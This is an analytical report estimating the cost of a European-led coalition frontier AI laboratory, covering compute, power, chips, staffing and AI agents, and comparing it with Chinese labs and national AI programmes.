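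The interim compute is expensive because the project needs it before its own buildings are ready. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. At that rate, $25 billion would last 20 months. A year's rent is $15 billion, more than the older Memphis site cost to build, which Epoch AI estimates at $12.9 billion. The contract may also cover part of the newer site, but the price shows how much a laboratory will pay to get chips immediately.

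### Five or six gigawatts

The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to one Epoch AI estimate. The project would need the equivalent of five or six such sites, or slightly fewer if Colossus 2's total includes the power used for cooling.

The $3 billion for electricity looks too low. Running 5–6 gigawatts for a year takes 44–53 terawatt-hours, which $3 billion would cover only at $57–68 per megawatt-hour. If the project added data centres steadily over four years, it would use about twice that in total. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the bill would be $9–11 billion. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, cites a European Commission finding that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Even at $9–11 billion, power would be only about 2% of the project's cost.

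Getting connected to the grid quickly is harder than paying for the electricity. Nič thinks the best prospects are France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula, which have cheap power, and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland, which already have connections of a gigawatt or more. Leicht would spread the data centres across several such regions and add Australia. His budget of $10 billion for the grid and generation therefore depends on most of the power already existing. It wouldn't have paid for France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, which cost more than €13 billion and supplies about 1.6 gigawatts.

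Europe would offer the same sites to American companies in an access deal. A government that gives its best grid connections to Anthropic or OpenAI has fewer left for its own project, so it can't assume it can switch from one plan to the other later.

### Buyouts, voters and missing items

The sum for buyouts is already out of date. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Europe's choices, puts Mistral's valuation at €21 billion, or about $24 billion. Buying Mistral outright would leave about $1 billion of that sum for Cohere and every other company on Leicht's list. The coalition could save money by hiring teams instead of buying companies, since Leicht doesn't want to keep the companies' structures.

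The $80 billion for political support, which is more than the payroll, would hold down electricity bills, compensate people who lose out because of the project and pay regions that accept data centres. The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely first members, have about 520 million inhabitants, so the sum comes to roughly $150 each over four years. He points out that some governments were already considering such measures, so part of the $80 billion may not be an extra cost. It is the hardest figure to check, because nobody knows what it would take to keep voters' support for four years.

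The list has no separate sum for data that experts write and correct, or for replacing worn-out and outdated chips. At Epoch AI's usual ratio, hardware would make up about $190–205 billion of the data-centre budget. If that hardware lasted five years, replacing it would cost around $40 billion a year. Leicht also expects governments to subsidise the project after it has a working model, until it can win enough customers.

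### What the leaders spend

Anthropic's accounts offer a check on these figures. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, takes that figure from the filing and reports that Anthropic also wants to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments and expects the company to need more. The two totals probably cover different sets of contracts, but either one is larger than Leicht's entire budget.

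According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it reached the frontier using a net total of only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, which is also modest by current standards.

A coalition could still need $500 billion, even though these figures might make that seem far too much. Anthropic started when frontier models were much cheaper, and customers have since paid many of its bills, whereas a coalition would have to put up the money in advance. Nič writes that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years, while European model developers earn less than 2% as much.

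Sales can also fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has to honour its computing contracts even though its customers can leave at any time. Governments could protect a coalition project from this risk by promising to use its models for years, but taxpayers would then carry the risk instead.

### Why estimates differ so much

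In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations suggested a budget of €30–35 billion for the first three years of a "CERN for AI", Science|Business reported. Later estimates are far higher.

| Estimate | Date | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Early 2025 | €30–35 billion over three years | $11–13 billion |
| Leicht | June 2026 | $500 billion over four years | $125 billion |
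| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | September 2026 | About €800 billion over three years | $304 billion |

The latest estimate of the yearly cost is more than twenty times the earliest. Part of the increase comes from a change of aim. A "CERN for AI" would be a research institution, whereas Leicht wants to match the best American companies and keep up with them.

Nič reports the €800 billion figure from *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* without breaking it down. That is about $912 billion, and 2.4 times as much per year as Leicht's estimate.

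A larger computing fleet could explain much of the difference. With ten gigawatts instead of five or six, Leicht's total comes within about $100–240 billion of the higher estimate. Rising annual spending could also explain the difference. A project that spent $125 billion in its first year and doubled its spending annually would spend $875 billion over three years.

### A target that keeps growing

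A coalition has to match what the leaders will have when its data centres open. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, it grows more than sixfold in two years.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Leicht's three million Blackwell chips would equal 7.5 million H100s, if each counts as two and a half. That is more than four times OpenAI's fleet, but if that fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 7.5 million in about August 2027, while the coalition was still building.

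The leaders' costs don't rise as fast as their capacity, but they do rise. Suppose that a project needs $125 billion in its first year and has to multiply its spending by *r* each year to keep up. Over four years it would spend, in billions of dollars,

125 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³).

| Growth in yearly spending | Total over four years |
|---|---|
| None | $500 billion |
| 25% | $721 billion |
| 50% | $1,016 billion |
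| 100% | $1,875 billion |

The last row is closest to Nvidia's recent sales, which doubled in a year, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four years of such growth would be extraordinary, and a coalition might get by with less if it used its chips more efficiently or found a better method. But approving a flat budget of $125 billion a year would mean relying on the leaders to slow down soon.

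The same reasoning can be used to check Leicht's guess that each six months of delay adds at least $100 billion to the cost. Adding $100 billion is a 20% increase in six months, or 44% in a year. If the cost instead doubled every year, like Nvidia's sales, six months of delay would add about $207 billion.

### Whether governments could pay

The EU, Canada and Australia, the likely first members, together produce about $25 trillion a year, so the project's $125 billion cost would be 0.5% of their output. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall below 0.4%. In 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their target for core defence spending from 2% to 3.5% of output by 2035, an increase three times as large as the first members' 0.5%.

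European governments have also raised comparable sums in past emergencies.

| Fund | Size |
|---|---|
| NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund (2020) | About €800 billion |
| Germany's infrastructure fund (2025) | €500 billion over 12 years |
| Leicht's project | About €440 billion over four years |
| Germany's energy price shield (2022) | Up to €200 billion |
| SAFE, the EU's defence loans (2025) | €150 billion |
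| Germany's special fund for its armed forces (2022) | €100 billion |

The comparison makes the project look easier to fund than it is, because those funds mostly paid for things whose value voters could see, such as wages, heating and railways. Much of that money also stayed at home, whereas about 40% of Leicht's budget would go on hardware, most of it American.

At $500 billion, the effort would still be enormous for a single technical project. geopolitique.eu's *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $30 billion and of the Apollo programme at $250 billion in current dollars. The closest match is Stargate, a commercial data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. CEPS's *Stargate and the fight for AI supremacy* (2025) describes how it was also meant to invest $500 billion over four years.

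European companies pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year, according to Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as reported by Huxiu. Leicht's whole budget equals about 20 months of those payments. But even with a European model, companies would still need most of what they buy with that money, such as databases, office software and somewhere to run them.

In 2024, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for an extra €800 billion of public and private investment in the EU every year, according to the AI Now Institute. That is about seven times the annual cost of Leicht's project. Governments have agreed to much less. The European Future AI Lab's starting budget, just over €1 billion according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, would cover about four days of spending on Leicht's project.

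### Chips and memory that others have already ordered

Even if governments found the money, the chips might not be available. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres. The project's hardware would cost less than two quarters of those data-centre sales. Buying it over four years would use 11–12% of Nvidia's current output by value.

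This is a plausible share for a very large customer, but other customers already want those chips. AI companies sign contracts years ahead, and a manufacturer can't double its output just because a new buyer offers a higher price, since new factories take years to build. Leicht warns that Nvidia may not have enough chips for all its best customers, even if Washington allows the sale.

The project could look for suppliers other than Nvidia. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia for its gigafactories, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. But AMD and Qualcomm are also American, and they compete with Nvidia for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

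Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip spends much of its time moving a model's weights in and out of memory, so it needs large amounts of very fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and firm AI orders now take up about half of all memory capacity. IDC expects the shortage to raise the average smartphone price by 29% in 2026. A coalition that needed memory for three million chips would bid against phone makers as well as AI companies.

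South Korea's membership could help because its government has some influence over two of the three suppliers, but Leicht doubts it would join at the start. Without South Korea, the coalition would do best to order early and pay deposits, but that means committing tens of billions of dollars before it has a laboratory or a proven team.

### Hiring what other laboratories know

Leicht divides the staff into three groups. Seven founders would share $2.5 billion, or about $360 million each. They would have to be people who could otherwise start their own frontier company. Around 150 senior researchers would earn $5–8 million a year, and about 3,000 technical staff would do the rest of the work.

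At those salaries, the senior researchers would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years, but he budgets $10 billion for them, or almost $17 million a year each. The technical staff would cost $40 billion, an average of about $3.3 million a year each. Their pay is so high because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay partly in shares. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they give up by leaving. Correcting the senior researchers' pay lowers staff costs to about $56 billion, which hardly changes the total.

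The compensation may cost more than he expected. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's shares rose so much in value that the company took an $80 billion paper loss when it had to revalue notes linked to them. The shares an employee would lose by leaving are now worth more as well. But once Anthropic is listed, its staff will be able to sell the shares they already own, and some may then feel rich enough to try something else.

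The salaries also buy knowledge of the leading laboratories' methods, which is why Leicht calls hiring from them "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers remember what failed too, which published papers usually leave out. Suppose a laboratory is considering 20 methods, each costs $50 million to test, and only two work. Testing all of them would cost $1 billion. A team that already knew which two worked could confirm them for $100 million and save months.

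This is easier in California than elsewhere, because state law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids them to take code or confidential documents, but in practice it can't easily stop an experienced engineer from avoiding a mistake that a previous team made.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds that little of the top AI talent works in Europe. Leicht would first hire respected researchers who come from the coalition's countries, give them real independence and let them recruit the others. He thinks researchers judge a laboratory by whether its leaders choose the right problems, so it would be a mistake to hire thousands of engineers before the founders.

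High pay alone does not guarantee success. Leicht bases his figures on the kind of pay packages Meta offered, and he describes Meta's laboratory as troubled by internal conflict. Meta also had billions of users, which a coalition would lack.

### Why a new laboratory needs other companies' agents

Leicht expects that by 2027 most workers at a frontier developer will be AI agents. To test an idea, someone has to write the code, start the run, diagnose any crashes and analyse the results. A researcher whose agents do this well can test more ideas in a week, but a new laboratory would start with worse agents than its competitors have.

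A simple calculation shows how this adds up. Let *a* be the speed at which the leader's researchers work with their agents, compared with working unaided, and let *b* be the newcomer's speed. After *t* months the newcomer has fallen behind by a further

(*a* − *b*) × *t*

months of unaided research. If the leader's agents double its speed and the newcomer's raise it by half, the newcomer loses nine months of unaided research in a year and a half. The leader could do that work in four and a half months, which is a longer delay than the three-month lag of the best open-weight model.

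The real difference could be smaller. Agents can write an experiment quickly, but it still has to wait for chips, so a laboratory with plenty of computing power can make up for some of the disadvantage. The newcomer could also use Kimi K3.1 Pro or a later open-weight model. But the leaders use models they haven't released, and they have ever more chips to run them on. The world's capacity for running agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Epoch AI, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026).

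Anthropic's plans suggest that the leading laboratories consider this decisive. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve the next AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Companies list every serious risk in such filings, so the warning isn't a forecast. But if a company with $131 billion in the bank thinks it can't keep up without such agents, a new laboratory is unlikely to manage without them.

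Leicht budgets $3 billion for foreign AI agents in the first 18 months, or about $630,000 a year for each employee. This is less than a fifth of what he would pay the average technical worker, even though he expects agents to make up most of the workforce. Doubling this budget would add less than 1% to the total cost. Finding a seller is the greater difficulty, since Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing frontier AI.

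He suggests that OpenAI might sell a large contract to set itself apart from Anthropic, or that an American company might agree before the US government took the project seriously. The coalition could also offer to run the agents on its own chips. That would appeal to a supplier short of computing power, but the coalition couldn't then use those chips for its own training runs.

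## What Chinese labs and smaller national programmes have achieved

Chinese laboratories are the only ones outside the United States that have come close to the frontier. They did it with far fewer chips than their American rivals, so they are the best evidence that a latecomer can catch up. Programmes in Europe, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf have had much less to spend, and their models are much further behind.

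### What the Chinese labs have built

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to the company's product site, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot chose which results to put first. On the broader index that Raschka uses, Kimi was about three months behind Anthropic's best public model in early December.

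Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3, which it had released in July, much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The score on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. So a lab that already has a strong base model can improve it noticeably within three months.

Moonshot also has its own capable research agents. In one internal test, Kimi worked on the software that controls a simulated human body. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but after 167 rounds of work it walked for 11.2 seconds. When one approach failed to improve the arm movements, Kimi ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. Moonshot picked this example as a showcase, but a new coalition laboratory would start with nothing comparable.

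Other Chinese companies are close behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that took Anthropic's sales to an annual rate of more than $65 billion. It adds that nobody had done valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and claims that the model rivals the leading American ones. But it has not published the weights, so foreigners can use the model only as a service, as with the leading American models.

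*Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists 18 key open-weight releases since February 2023. Eleven are Chinese, five are American and two are French. Nine of the ten released since January 2025 are Chinese.

### Fewer and weaker chips

China's computing power is much less impressive than its models. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite pictures. They counted the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

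Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 13% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

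The chips explain much of the gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each do about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so one of them can replace more than three 910Cs. The Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work. If Horinger's three working buildings are about the same size, each megawatt there supports roughly 380 H100-equivalents, against 900 to 1,200 at Colossus 2. China can partly make up for this by using more power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme of new generating capacity that could help China narrow the gap.

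Electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, though. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Huawei's chips have become good enough to serve customers. DeepSeek already handles substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chip, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The system was faster because it already had most of the input in memory from earlier requests.

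Serving a finished model is easier than training a new one, because each request can run on a small group of chips, while training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. In their account, the companies work together because DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove that its chips work. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips.

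Huawei is not yet a real alternative to Nvidia for a coalition. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because demand inside China was so high. By December, Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing abroad, but customers who rent it depend on a Chinese company just as others depend on an American one.

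### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The belief that frontier AI is cheap comes largely from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, which gave the cost of training as $5.576 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The same report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version made for the Chinese market, for about 57 days. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure. A company repeating the work would also have to work out what methods to use, something DeepSeek had paid for separately.

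DeepSeek's reported training cost still reflects real efficiency. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run, two years earlier, cost $40 million, seven times as much. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because a router inside the model sends each token to a few specialised parts. With this design, known as a mixture of experts, each training step takes about as much computation as in a model one-eighteenth the size.

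DeepSeek's later fundraising is the best evidence against the myth that advanced AI can be built for a few million dollars. The company raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside round in June 2026 (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*) and almost $16 billion more in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Together the two rounds would pay for more than 4,000 training runs at $5.6 million each. The state-owned Global Times reported that the main priority for the second round was computing power (*DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, 2026). It also cited an analyst who expects most leading Chinese models to reach five to eight trillion parameters within a year.

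Even so, DeepSeek's $23 billion is less than a fifth of what Leicht's project would spend in a year, and about a sixth of what Anthropic has raised. Chinese labs stay a few months behind the leaders on far less money, though not as little as DeepSeek's number suggests.

### How the Chinese labs keep up

Efficiency has continued to matter since V3. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so each can build on the others' work, though American laboratories can read the same papers.

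The second reason is American chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before Washington banned their sale to China in 2022. Smugglers have since brought in many more. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, which was legal because the chips never entered China. A South China Morning Post report, summarised by the Russian site ServerNews in October, forecast that this foreign capacity would equal about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than twelve times the capacity of Horinger, but the forecast predates the American rule of November.

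Distillation is the most disputed reason. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A team that does this pays for each difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

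An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying that better engineering, data and model design also contributed. Both sides have an interest in their own version, but a recent delay provides some evidence that distillation matters. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation affects at least how fast a follower can move. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on schedule in the same period, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

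OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese bank or carmaker that wants a capable model usually has to choose a Chinese one. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers days after it launched Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

Some of these customers are also investors. Tencent and the battery maker CATL put the most into DeepSeek's second round, and the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely and the delivery company Meituan also took part. State investors supplied about 27% of that round, compared with 2% of the first, according to figures from The Information that the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi published. High-Flyer had paid for the research before the first round, so state money followed DeepSeek's success. The government also encourages distillation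 in its policy for AI in manufacturing, but does not tell companies to use American models for it.

### What the November rule may do to Moonshot

The American rule of 19 November targets the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to people who spoke to The Business Times, Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects each one to take a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. The rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

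A longer interval raises a follower's average lag even if each new model is as good as before. If *r* is the lag on release day and *I* is the interval between releases, the average lag is

*r* + *I*/2.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. The lag would average five months and peak at eight if releases were six months apart, or average eight months and peak at fourteen if they were twelve months apart. The increase could be larger in practice, since a laboratory with less computing power would probably also be further behind on release day.

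But Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access. The rule requires licences and does not ban all rentals, and Moonshot could move some of its work to Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek has done. The company also has reason to stress the harm while governments are still arguing about the rule. Still, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* finds that Washington and the American laboratories are closing off several methods at once that Chinese developers have long relied on. The three-month lag of December 2026 was therefore measured before these restrictions had taken full effect.

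### What a middle power could copy

A coalition would have some of China's advantages, but not all.

| Chinese advantage | Could a coalition copy it? |
|---|---|
| Efficient methods | Yes, because the Chinese labs publish many of them |
| American chips | Yes, and openly, for as long as Washington allows the sales |
| Distilling American models | Only against the suppliers' terms, though it could use Chinese open-weight models as teachers |
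| A home market without American competitors | Only by keeping better products away from its own companies |
| Corporate and state money | Yes |
| Home-made AI chips | Not for many years |
| Several competing laboratories | Only if it splits its budget |

Access to chips is the clearest advantage a middle power has over China. French and Japanese companies can buy Nvidia's newest products directly, while Chinese ones have to smuggle them, rent them or do without. However, China has spent years preparing to lose American chips, and Europe has no equivalent of Huawei to fall back on.

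China's protected market would be the hardest to reproduce. American suppliers stayed away, so China did not have to make its companies give up Claude or ChatGPT. A European government would have to ban products that people already use, which Leicht warns would make its own firms less competitive. Government contracts could create some demand without a ban, but public bodies such as hospitals and tax offices use much less AI than the whole economy.

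Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, a coalition could take a shortcut by downloading a Chinese base model and doing the later training itself, with its own data and tests. That would save the cost of the first and longest stage of training, and the coalition could run the resulting model on its own machines. But it would still need someone to publish the next base model, and its intelligence services might not trust a model whose original training they can't inspect. The coalition could quickly build up a team and a useful product this way, but it wouldn't become independent.

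### National champions and public models

Regular measurements of lag cover the best open-weight models, which are all Chinese or American, so evidence on other countries' models is indirect. The table gives the most recent comparable information for each programme, though some may have released better models since.

| | Money | Computing power | Notable model | Evidence on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
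| Mistral (France) | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a site near Paris | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Not among Lambert's key releases since December 2023 |
| Cohere (Canada), combined with Aleph Alpha (Germany) | $600 million raised by Cohere in 2025 | Rented, with up to C$240 million of Canadian public support | Command A, March 2025 | Never among Lambert's key releases |
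| South Korea | 530 billion won, or about $390 million | 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to the whole country | LG's K-EXAONE, January 2026 | Seventh among open-weight models at its release |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion planned over five years | About 27,500 Nvidia chips for Noetra | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | Its developers compared it with GPT-3.5, from 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | No comparable total | American approval for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips in November 2025 | K2 Think, September 2025 | Built on an Alibaba model from a year earlier |
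| Switzerland | 20 million francs, plus time on a public supercomputer | More than 10,000 Nvidia chips, shared with other research | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | About level with a Meta model from July 2024 |

Mistral comes closest to being a frontier company. It trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia chips, about 1.5 times as many as DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier. The chips for its site near Paris are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s, or about 3% of Colossus 2. Lambert's list includes two Mistral models from 2023, when the company was a few months old and a small team could still make one of the best open models, but none of its later models. The list is one researcher's judgement of which releases mattered, but it is consistent with the rising cost of making such a model.

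Before they combined, Cohere and Aleph Alpha had both given up trying to match the largest models. Cohere designed Command A to run on only two chips, because its customers are companies that want to run AI on their own machines. Aleph Alpha's founder said in 2024 that having a European language model was not enough to make a business, and the company turned to software that helps governments and firms use any model. Both choices make commercial sense, but they mean we can't use the combined company's results to judge how well a serious attempt at the frontier would do.

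Other governments can learn most from South Korea's programme. In August 2025 the government chose five teams and announced that it would reduce them in stages to two, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It dropped two teams in the first round, in January 2026. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model failed the programme's independence requirement because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. LG built a respectable model in a few months. But the whole programme's budget would cover little more than one day's spending on Leicht's project.

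If each of the 260,000 chips promised to South Korea counts as two and a half H100s, together they equal 650,000 H100s, more than half the computing power of Colossus 2. Most are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, which will use them for factories, cars and cloud services as well as for language models. A national total like this therefore overstates what AI developers can use now, though it does show what a country could bring together in an emergency.

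Japan's National Institute of Informatics released LLM-jp-3 with all the training data and reported that the model was better than GPT-3.5, which was then two years old. Japan puts more of its effort into industry, however, and a comparison with general models would not measure most of what it hopes to get from Noetra, its newer industrial programme.

The Gulf states have the money and the electricity that Europe finds hard to provide. The Emirates' Falcon 180B led a widely used ranking of open models in September 2023. Two years later, a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a small reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Meanwhile, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed to host very large data centres, mostly for American companies and with American chips that need Washington's approval. They have moved towards access deals, though they could afford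 a large share of a frontier project.

Apertus has the most modest aim and has largely achieved it. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They released the weights, data and training code, so that anyone can check how it works. Mozilla's chief technology officer presents the Swiss model as an example of technology that its users own and could not have rented. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took

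6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

about one-sixteenth of the threshold in California's law. A public team can evidently train a large model competently on public machines. But it released a model about as good as one that Meta had already given away more than a year earlier, and anyone who wanted only the capability could have downloaded Meta's.

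### The European Union's plans

The EU plans to spend far more than any of these programmes. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven gigafactories that would cost about €30 billion in public and private money. It wants them working by mid-2028, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported.

With 100,000 chips each, Europe's seven gigafactories would have 700,000. If these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, their computing power would equal that of 1.75 million H100s, well above the equivalent of 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in August 2026. But Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months. If that continued until mid-2028, the largest site would have the equivalent of almost ten million H100s, more than five times as much as all seven gigafactories together. Newer chips in Europe or a slowdown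 in America would narrow the gap, but Europe would still be very unlikely to match a single leading site.

Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, and €30 billion is about 6% of that. By Leicht's figures, 700,000 chips would need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts, while Anthropic has agreements for up to ten gigawatts of new capacity. Anthropic can also use its computing power for one family of models, whereas the gigafactories will serve researchers, start-ups and established companies across the continent.

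The European Frontier AI Initiative is the part of the plan that comes closest to building a frontier model. Its laboratory's starting budget of just over €1 billion is enough to pay good researchers and test new methods, but it is about 5% of what DeepSeek needed to raise in 2026 to stay competitive by conventional means.

The Commission's own experts seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (July 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 specialists from companies, universities, think tanks and governments. They considered models below the frontier an imperfect substitute for the best ones. They argued that Europe should first make itself attractive to investors, above all with more computing power and energy within two years, because private investment drives frontier AI everywhere. Some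 also wanted public money for a few risky projects with a large possible reward. The experts recommended working with trusted partners that face the same constraints, and using Europe's market, rules and industry as leverage to secure access.

The experts argued for both building and access deals, and left politicians to decide how much to spend on each. They thought the next one or two years could be decisive, but recommended targets for 2030. The forum met in April, two months before the June order, so the experts could not consider the clearest example of what Europe was worried about.

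On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint to the Commission and warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The blueprint calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. It also aims to raise Europe's share of the world's computing power to 15% by 2030, the same target Schnitzer and colleagues had proposed in September.

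The gigafactories would contribute little to that target. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If that doubled every year, it would reach about 97 million after two and a half years, and the seven sites would hold less than 2% of it. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, they would hold about 1%. Most of the increase would have to come from private data centres, and the companies with the most money to build them are American.

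Europe could therefore reach 15% without its own frontier laboratory, since American data centres on its soil would count in full. That would suit an access deal, because Europe would have something valuable to threaten or protect. For a coalition project, the useful measure would be how many chips European governments could assign to it within a few weeks.

### Meta, xAI and Amazon

Money and chips have not been enough to put Meta at the frontier. Its Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was only 71 days behind the best closed model by Raschka's measure. In 2025 Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects, twice the cost of all seven gigafactories. It also paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive came to lead Meta's new laboratory, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet in October 2026 its new model,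 Muse Wonder, ranked below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of overall ability, as Franzen reported. Moonshot had only a small fraction of Meta's resources.

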